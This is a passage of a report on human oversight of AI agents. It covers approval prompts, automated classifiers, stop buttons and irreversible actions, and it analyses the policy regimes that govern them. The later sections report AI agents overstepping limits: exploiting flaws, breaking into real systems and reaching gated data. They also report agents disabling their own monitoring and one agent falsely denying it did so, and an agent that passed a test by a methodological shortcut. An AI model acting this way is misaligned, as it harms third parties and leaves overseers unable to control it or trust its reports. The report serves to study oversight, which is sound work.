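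The researchers did not test any agents, so a company may have safeguards, such as isolating its agent, that it never documented. The figures are also nearly a year old, and companies have released many agents since. But the sample favours large and prominent companies, which have the most resources to write such documents, so disclosure could well be worse among smaller ones. A business that wanted to follow Singapore's advice and choose an agent with suitable controls would often have had to rely on the seller's claims about them.

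The index also shows that platforms for building agents commonly offer safeguards as options and leave the customer to set them up. HubSpot's platform, for instance, requires approval for actions by default, but an agent that starts automatically when data changes can run without approval. The AI Act's division between provider and deployer has the same weakness of leaving safeguards to the customer.

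### The White House Accord and the company auditor

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence follows a quite different model. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American AI companies signed it in September 2026. The signatories promised four layers of protection: controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the agreement is voluntary but "morally binding", and leaves room for later federal legislation.

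The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the administration's AI task force agreed on some with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That wording would cover the summer's incidents, in which agents under test broke into other organisations' systems.

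A company's finance department has an equivalent of this arrangement, though pilots and drivers do not. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. Outside auditors examine the accounts and, at larger companies, those controls too, and a committee of independent directors oversees the auditor. The White House's published milestones don't mention this law, so the connection is an inference. The accounting firm EY seems to see the accord similarly. In *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, Duggan (2026) treats it as a matter of board oversight and files it under audit.

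A financial auditor samples a company's records rather than watching every payment, and checks them against accounting standards that the company did not write. A public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors' work. The accord's minimum standards, by contrast, are the companies' internal ones. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors also have no deadline. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assessments and would profit from demand for accredited ones, but financial auditing had the same problem before 2002, and Congress thought it serious enough to create a new regulator.

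Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of the White House's terms as "police yourselves". That fairly describes who enforces the accord, though an outside auditor could find problems that a company's own staff had missed or preferred to ignore. An audit is the wrong tool for catching a mistake as it happens. It would not have stopped Knight Capital's router during those 45 minutes, but a good auditor might have noticed months earlier that the $2 million limit was not connected to anything.

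### The borrowed duties side by side

In this table, "named" means that the policy itself refers to the older practice, and "inferred" means that the duty closely resembles it.

| Duty | Predecessor | Assumption about the human | Does the policy test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent's access beforehand (Singapore, Google) | Access rights for software (named) | An administrator can foresee what the task requires | Partly: Singapore recommends testing the limits before release |
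| Give each agent an identity (Singapore) | Staff logins (named) | Someone knows the agent exists and answers for it | Partly: a central register shows who is responsible, but not whether they pay attention |
| Approve serious actions (Singapore, OpenAI, Anthropic) | A manager's sign-off (inferred) | The approver understands the request and reads it | Singapore suggests tracking rejections and response times |
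| Watch the agent live (OpenAI) | Autopilot (inferred) | The user stays alert and reacts in time | The index records the feature but no test of users' attention |
| Keep staff in practice (Singapore) | Training for pilots and plant operators (inferred) | People retain skills that they seldom use | No |
| Double-check what the agent reports (Singapore) | Chatbot (inferred) | The user can find an error before it does harm | No |
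| Release the agent gradually (Singapore) | Software releases (named) | Early users meet the problems that later users will have | Partly, through continued monitoring |
| Hire an auditor and involve the board (White House) | Corporate audit (inferred) | Reviewers are independent and have a sound standard to apply | Not in the published milestones |

The duties that depend least on people paying attention are the easiest to test. A company can check in an afternoon whether an agent can open a forbidden folder, but it takes much longer to find out whether a manager still reads the fiftieth request, and the manager may behave differently during the test.

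### Where the policies depart from their models

Aviation law gives the pilot final authority and expects the pilot to correct the autopilot. IMDA, by contrast, states that continuous human oversight of all agent work "becomes impractical at scale", so it puts limits on the agent before anyone has to watch it. GovTech went further after its first release. To reduce the burden on approvers, it let developers run agents in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, where the agents could carry out some commands without asking each time. The repair to the 737 MAX followed similar reasoning.

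In another departure, IMDA recommends blocking an action by default if a supervisor can't be reached or no approval policy covers the action. This rule suits office work, which can usually wait, much better than it would suit an aircraft in flight, but even an office task may have no safe stopping point halfway through.

Dayos, a company whose case study appears in the framework, scored every type of request to its IT help desk on severity, reversibility, and whether a person could realistically review the action at each step. Few older regimes made that last criterion explicit. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample of them biweekly. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

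Dayos's scheme is more honest than sending everything to a nominal approver, but it depends heavily on the scores. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible. Yet if the agent gives an impostor a new password, the company can later restore the account but can't make any files the impostor copied secret again. Whoever decides which actions are reversible may therefore matter more to safety than the reviewer who audits them afterwards.

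### What a complete arrangement has to specify

A duty such as "a human must approve payments" leaves out most of what makes approval work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for filling in the rest, developed from a seminar of researchers in computer science, psychology, law and other fields. The template first covers the task, the AI system, the people using it and their organisation. It then covers the oversight separately, including its goals, its staff and their authority, their supporting technology, and how they monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene.

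Gaube and colleagues recommend doing this for three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, someone corrects or stops individual actions. In the systemic layer, developers look for patterns across many actions and change the system. In the compliance layer, someone checks that the organisation meets its legal and contractual duties. Singapore's checkpoints belong mostly to the first layer and its monitoring advice to the second, while the accord's auditors and board committees fit best in the third. A company that signed the accord and did nothing else would have people reviewing its controls but might have nobody able to stop a particular email.

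The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who did what showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The accord could create the same risk among its internal team, outside auditor and board committee unless each company settles which of them must act on a warning. The trials show that the template can expose gaps on paper, but not that organisations using it have fewer accidents, which is how Gaube and colleagues say oversight should be judged.

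Their conditions for success are more specific than anything in the agent policies. The overseer must have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly, and be able to act while a useful action is still available. The furniture maker's owner had full authority over the agent but received no information before the rejections went out and could not recall them afterwards. An approval checkpoint would have given the owner a chance to stop the emails, but a request that read "Send 130 rejection emails?" would not have shown that one applicant had lost her place because of a career break. To judge the ranking properly, the owner would have needed to see the reasons for it and read many of the CVs, which was the work the agent was supposed to save.

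## Do people catch dangerous actions when an agent asks for approval?

A rule that a person must approve an agent's serious actions works only if the person reads each request and refuses the bad ones. Singapore's checkpoints and the approval steps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents all depend on this. Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents in large numbers. In a 2026 experiment, more than a thousand participants approved about six in seven dangerous commands.

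### What the person sees

A coding agent reads and edits files and runs commands, which are text instructions that tell a computer to, for example, install a program or delete a folder. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code asked for approval by default before it changed a file or ran a command. The programmer sees the proposed command and can allow it once, tell the software to stop asking about commands of that kind, or refuse.

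When a person refuses an action, the agent usually tries another way to finish the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One interviewee had refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex had found a harmless alternative or a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people choose between refusing one action, such as opening a password file, and ruling out anything that needs the password.

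The user may also be unable to tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a programmer who approves "python3 setup.py" lets the computer run whatever that script contains. The study examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and the user's review was part of the problem in 105 of them. Usually the user had switched on automatic approval to avoid hundreds of prompts, and in 31 cases the prompt gave too little information to judge the action.

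One remedy is to ask less often by running the agent in a sandbox, where the software can approve most commands by itself. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that this cut approval prompts by 84%. But someone has to set up the sandbox correctly, and an agent that needs the internet or a company database can't stay entirely inside it.

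### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

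The testers blocked the dangerous command 143 times, or in 13.6% of cases. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that it had allowed. That leaves 110 commands that neither blocked. Having a tester check everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

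Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who saw it after 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Automation complacency would produce this pattern, though tiredness could have contributed. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points in a session and don't show how any one person changed.

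There are two reasons to be careful with the 13.6% figure. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the result in an announcement that also told customers they would get more work done with fewer interruptions. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. A programmer whose own database is at risk might read the prompts more carefully, although she might also be busier and more used to them. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is probably too wide for these problems to explain fully, but the exact figure may be different in an ordinary office.

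Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have done different work in each. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

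People did much better in an independent experiment where bad actions were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far.

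For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. Participants still approved 46% of those seven, so fewer prompts didn't make people noticeably stricter. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far.

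Some of those approvals may have been sensible. For example, many travellers would be glad if the agent called the airport to confirm a flight, even though nobody had told it to. Yan measured whether people held the agent to its task, not whether they could spot a dangerous command, such as one that would wipe a disk. Still, a person who sees a questionable request every few minutes has a reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers saw only one in a whole session, which is probably closer to ordinary work.

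### A team's month of prompts

Suppose ten programmers each use a coding agent for 20 hours a week, which Anthropic gives as the average for Claude Code users. Assume that the agent asks for approval ten times an hour and that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. Over four weeks the team gets 8,000 requests, of which eight are dangerous. Applying the rates from the experiment gives these expected results:

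| Who decides | Share blocked | Blocked, out of 8 | Missed, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, on average | 13.6% | 1.1 | 6.9 |
| A person early in a session | 17% | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| A person after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| The classifier | 89% | 7.1 | 0.9 |

The number of misses depends on the assumed danger rate. If only one request in 10,000 were dangerous, the team would miss about 0.7 dangerous requests a month with human approval and 0.09 with the classifier. Not every miss would be a disaster, since a deleted folder may have a backup.

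The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. At that rate, it would block about 32 of the team's harmless requests in a month. The agent usually has to try again after each of these blocks, which most teams would probably accept in exchange for six fewer dangerous commands.

### Why do people reject plans but approve commands?

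Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. Anthropic interprets the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate alone is poor evidence that people miss dangerous actions, since few rejections can also mean that few requests were bad. Plan rejections aren't necessarily a sign of vigilance either, because a programmer may send back a safe plan to get a different design. To find out whether people are better at catching danger in plans, researchers would have to hide a dangerous step in some plans and count how many people noticed.

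The contrast suggests that people are better placed to judge plans than individual commands. A programmer usually sees a plan before the work starts and can compare it with what she wanted. Judging a command partway through may require knowing what 20 earlier commands did. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found a similar pattern when they surveyed 203 developers about why they stepped in. 65% had done so because the agent misunderstood the task, 51% because it changed more than they asked, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

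But approving the plan doesn't ensure that each command is safe. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. A person could easily have approved a plan to "delete old branches", and only the command would have shown which copies the agent would delete. A person is well placed to decide which branches to delete, but software has to check that the agent deletes only those.

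### A prompt that states the consequence

People may miss dangerous actions partly because the approval request leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the user can't tell from the request that sending the file would break their rule.

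Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of approval prompt. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. People who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When the prompt added exact details, such as the file and recipient, they approved 43%. A third version also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of what the agent had done, and people approved 32.5%. The fourth version gave the same facts as the third but joined them into one statement, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and people approved 24%.

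Showing people more information helped a lot, but the further gain from the summary was small enough to be chance in a study this size. Approval of safe requests also fell slightly, from 92% to 86%, so the longer prompts may have made people a little more suspicious of everything. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the summary or the log.

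Better prompts take longer to read. The typical decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 with the summary. For the team with 8,000 requests a month, that would raise review time from about 36 hours a month to 74. No programmer will keep reading summaries for every command, and a quarter of unsafe requests would still get through if they did. People do have time to read a full explanation for a few serious actions a week, such as a payment or a mass email.

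### An AI takes over the approvals

Many programmers had stopped approving individual actions well before Anthropic changed the default. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and many users had written standing rules that allowed almost any command. Without a classifier, these people would probably have had no check at all.

Auto mode doesn't check routine actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. Other actions go to the classifier, which looks for actions such as irreversible deletion, sending data outside the company and switching off security logs. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so the agent couldn't use them to mislead the classifier. A quick check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one re-examines them.

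The second check reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. In a test on 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than the user wanted, the full system missed 17%. In most of these misses, it identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite a project's shared history. Programmers who approve on reflex make a similar mistake when they assume that a command is safe because it belongs to a task they requested.

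On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, starting on 14 August. Users who had already set a different default could keep it. Large business customers still had to opt in, though the company planned to change their default too. In October it said that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps, which people use for much more than writing code. OpenAI has moved in the same direction with Codex, whose Auto-review feature passes the final approval to a separate reviewer agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

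The classifier is itself an AI system, so someone has to oversee it. Anthropic writes its basic instructions, and customers can add their own rules. A customer can look through the blocked actions to find false alarms, but the misses are among the thousands of actions that went ahead, so finding them takes deliberate tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier for Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the attacks were harsher than normal use, so the 7% doesn't predict how often the classifier fails in real work. The agent and the classifier also come from the same company, and could conceivably misread a user's request in the same way.

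If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user then has to judge individual commands in a session that has already gone wrong, perhaps after weeks without practice. Bainbridge saw the same difficulty in control rooms. But a prompt that appears once a month is more likely to get the user's attention than the fiftieth in an afternoon.

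Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves when the agent is working on production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. It reported that people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the experiment tested people clicking through a stream of mostly harmless requests, not an engineer examining one change to a system they know. The advice makes sense if a company keeps such reviews few and separate from everyday prompts, and gives the engineer time to do them.

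### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Before the default changed, Anthropic studied how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

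Anthropic reads this as a change of method. Newcomers check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. They may have learned which moments deserve attention, as an experienced manager does with staff. On this reading, a law requiring approval of every action would add delay without making anyone safer, and Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, advises governments against such laws. The testers' low block rate in August gives governments a reason to doubt such a law, but in Yan's study, people who had to decide on every action blocked more of the actions that went too far than either of the other groups did.

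The same figures are also consistent with growing complacency. People who have switched on automatic approval can no longer refuse a command in advance, so they correct the agent mainly by interrupting it. They could interrupt more often even while paying less attention. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the old default pushed newcomers towards approving each step. People most often interrupted to supply missing information or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Neither reason shows that they were catching dangerous actions in time.

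Surveys also give mixed evidence. Among the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents while the agents worked, but a third of those asked about permission requests said they had become less careful with them. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" as similar requests kept coming. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it with closer checks or more safeguards. In many kinds of work, these developers were also more likely to approve actions without a close look.

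A skilled developer can still be complacent, noticing at once that an agent is building the wrong feature but approving a command that exposes a password. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern among developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. 61% of them often approved at least one kind of action without close review, only slightly less than the 67% of other developers who did. Reviewing the code afterwards doesn't replace reviewing the action, because a command that deletes data or sends a secret elsewhere may leave no trace in the code.

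Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more prompts. Training that consists mainly of warnings therefore seems unlikely to fix the problem.

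### Developers and biologists at work

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Instead, they put their effort into setting limits, agreeing on a plan and splitting the work into small pieces at the start, and reviewing the result at the end.

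Developers took shortcuts even in the final review. Some assumed that the agent had followed the plan, or that code that passed its tests was correct. Others skimmed the agent's summary, or trusted it most when they knew least about the subject. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. These habits were not universal and depended on the stakes. One participant read and approved every line of serious software, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration.

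Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary because there is more work than anyone could check. That seems fair, but a test only catches the errors its writer thought of. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, show how an agent can pass a test and still be wrong. They observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all.

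That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they checked how the agent had reached its answer. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With another set of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

The lead researcher also described a subtler error. In a task about walking, the agent has to label each video frame by whether a leg is on the ground or in the air. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one. If the agent confuses the two conventions, every label shifts by one frame, but the program runs without errors and the graph looks plausible.

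A permission prompt would not have helped in either case, because none of the commands was dangerous. A careful person would have approved them, and a good classifier would have let them through. The furniture maker's agent raises a similar problem, because sending a rejection email is harmless if the agent has ranked the applicant properly. To catch the mistake, someone has to know how the work should be done and see how the agent did it.

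A complete record doesn't make that easy. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages totalled 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper, and the answer was two cities. Passi and Singh would rather have companies show the few signs that matter for a particular task. The biologists already had one for the walking task, a graph of the left and right front legs, which should move in turn. The graph shows at a glance whether the agent is analysing the right movement, but it wouldn't reveal labels that are one frame out.

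## Can an agent be stopped, its actions undone and its failures reported?

Approval prompts and classifiers both let some harmful actions through. When that happens, oversight depends on whether someone can stop the agent, undo its actions and tell the people affected. Rules for machines, drones, cars and aircraft cover all three, but they assume that a stopped system does no harm, that a system won't look for a way past its limits, and that people notice when something has gone badly wrong.

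### What a stop leaves behind

Under the EU's Machinery Directive, most factory machines need an emergency stop that halts the dangerous movement quickly without creating new risks. Cutting the power is often enough, as with a conveyor belt, which stays where it is without power. But cutting the power to a crane that holds scrap metal with an electromagnet would drop the metal. Engineers therefore choose a way of stopping that suits the machine, and the directive exempts machines on which a stop button wouldn't reduce the danger.

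A drone can't safely cut its motors above a street, so many drones that lose their radio link climb to a preset height and fly back to where they took off. This usually works because the launch point was clear a few minutes earlier, although a van may have parked there since.

A car at level 3 or above can generally slow down and stop with its hazard lights on, but even this can go wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software prescribed pulling over after some collisions, which was safe only if nobody was under the car. The robotaxi then moved towards the roadside and dragged her about 20 feet.

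The designers of these systems could choose a safe state in advance because they knew what the machine would be doing when it stopped, but an agent may be doing almost anything.

Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier €9,000 from an account that holds €2,000. It closes a fixed-term deposit early, which forfeits the interest, and moves €8,000 into the account. If the owner stops it then, she has lost the interest and the supplier hasn't been paid. A few seconds later, the payment may already have gone through, because an instant euro payment arrives within ten seconds. Her bank generally can't take it back unless the supplier agrees.

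Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's 100,000 customer records to a new database table, and someone stops it after 60,000. If the shop's website already reads only the new table, 40,000 customers can't log in. Programmers solved this problem decades ago with the transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If the agent had made the whole move in one transaction, the database would have discarded the unfinished work and the shop would have carried on as before.

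That is as good a safe state as any machine has, but it exists only inside one database. A bank, an airline and an email server don't share a transaction. For work that one transaction can't cover, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed "sagas" in 1987. In a saga, each step has a compensating step, and if the sequence fails, software runs the compensating steps in reverse order. An agent that had booked a flight and then a hotel would cancel the hotel and then the flight. Some actions, such as sending an email, have no real compensating step. A company could have its agents name the compensating step before each action and ask a person about any action that has none.

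### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to let an overseer interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure, so it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives providers some discretion.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that kill switches and rollbacks can work for many agents. For a kill switch to shut a system down after certain events, someone must anticipate and specify those events, but agents often work in situations nobody has foreseen. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, and there may be no such state to return to after an irreversible action.

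The objection to kill switches applies mainly to automatic ones. A person can press a button for a reason nobody anticipated, if they are watching and react quickly enough. Claude Code's users often can't do that. Anthropic found that the median turn (a stretch in which the agent works without a break) lasted about 45 seconds. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and the user may well have stopped watching by then.

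Automatic stops can work where a company knows what to look for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, describes a classifier that detects when a model under test aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built it after its models had broken into other organisations' systems, so the company knew which events to look for. The furniture maker had no such experience when the office agent started rejecting applicants. A cap on outgoing emails needs less foresight, since it stops the agent at a set number, whatever the emails contain.

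The objection to rollbacks is harder to answer, and much depends on what "safe state" means, which the Act doesn't define. If it means only that the system does no further harm, an agent that stops after its sixtieth rejection letter might comply. If it means that the halt leaves nobody in a dangerous or unfair position, the agent doesn't comply, and its provider may be unable to promise that it ever will. The first reading is easier to apply to agents, but it provides no remedy for the 60 rejected applicants.

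### How many of an agent's actions are irreversible?

The problem would be smaller than these examples suggest if agents rarely did anything irreversible. In its February study of how people use agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. The company took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public interface, which other businesses use to build agents on its models. A tool call is a request to use a tool, such as to read a file or send an email. Claude classified each call using the instructions and conversation up to that point. An email to a customer counted as irreversible.

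The 0.8% figure is a share of actions, but people probably care more about the share of tasks that include an irreversible action. If these actions were spread evenly, a task of 12 tool calls would have a 9% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹²), and a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They probably cluster in certain tasks, which would make both percentages lower. Anthropic's sample can't be used to check this because the company couldn't reliably link separate calls into sessions.

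The sample also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and a coding agent that edits a file 200 times counts 200 times. An office agent can have a very different mix of calls. If the furniture maker's agent used one call to read each of 140 applications, one to look up each applicant and one to send each of the 130 rejections, nearly a third of its 410 calls were irreversible.

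Claude's classifications are also limited, because Claude saw only each call and its context and might not know whether a deleted file had a backup. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, although they checked the method against internal data where possible. They also could not tell real actions from tests, and many of the calls that looked riskiest seemed to be security evaluations. The sample covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, when few businesses outside software were using agents heavily.

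The percentage also treats all irreversible actions alike, whether the agent sent a slightly rude email or a large payment. And an agent can cause harm without changing any data. If it shows a patient's record to the wrong person, the database stays the same, but nobody can undo the disclosure.

Even so, if as few as 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, a company could practically follow Singapore's advice and have a person approve each one. The company would first need to measure the share for its own agent, because an agent that writes to customers all day could have a far higher share than one that edits code.

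### Agents that look for another route

People who rely on a stop button or a list of forbidden actions assume that the system will stay within the limits they set. Autopilots and drones can fail dangerously, but they don't search for another way to reach a goal. The 737 MAX's MCAS pushed the nose down again after the pilots corrected it, but it was repeating one programmed movement in response to one faulty sensor. A drone that reaches the edge of its permitted area may hover or turn back, and its operator doesn't have to worry that it will look for another way to reach its destination.

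In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cases of their agents doing something like that. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins it had reported in the summer.

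Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as defining this as working around a restriction, instead of stopping, when Claude can't complete a task as given. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make this less likely.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared two weeks later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected, as was its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

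In OpenAI's October cases, agents weakened the oversight system itself. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team while making a repair, because of an earlier instruction not to send messages that applied to a different part of the work. Another agent removed a program's connection to the monitoring system while moving the program, then falsely told the user it hadn't. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and both took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

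OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. Persistence is a plausible reason for removing a monitor that seems to block a task. It explains the false denial less well, because the agent didn't need to mislead the user to finish the work.

It is uncertain how common such behaviour is outside the laboratory. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions, or about 170 sessions. That is a lot for a kind of failure that autopilots don't have.

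Some evidence also suggests that tests make agents look worse than they are in ordinary use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did better in real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and wrong descriptions of the test's purpose moved the results in opposite directions. An agent that misunderstands a test's purpose may therefore break a rule that it would follow in real work.

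This could matter for the summer's break-ins, where Anthropic's models were told the exercise was a simulation without internet access, which was untrue because of a configuration mistake. It matters less for OpenAI's two October cases, which arose from routine coding instructions. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its agents behave better with customers than in tests, although it published the unfavourable cases too.

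The October disclosures give overseers reason not to rely on an agent's own reports the way a cockpit crew relies on the autopilot's display and alarms. An agent that can edit its own alarms, or misreport having done so, can't be the main source of information about itself. Companies already handle a similar risk by keeping the clerk who pays the bills away from the records that the auditor will check. An agent's monitoring needs the same separation. Otherwise the agent could defeat a stop button by switching off the alert that would give someone a reason to press it.

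### Two incidents that the victims did not notice

When an airliner crashes, the airline, the airport and usually the public know within hours. But two agent incidents in 2026 went unreported for more than 11 weeks, and the affected organisations hadn't noticed either.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the first incident from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health body, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs.

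OpenAI took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. According to Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained that the company had taken too long to reveal it.

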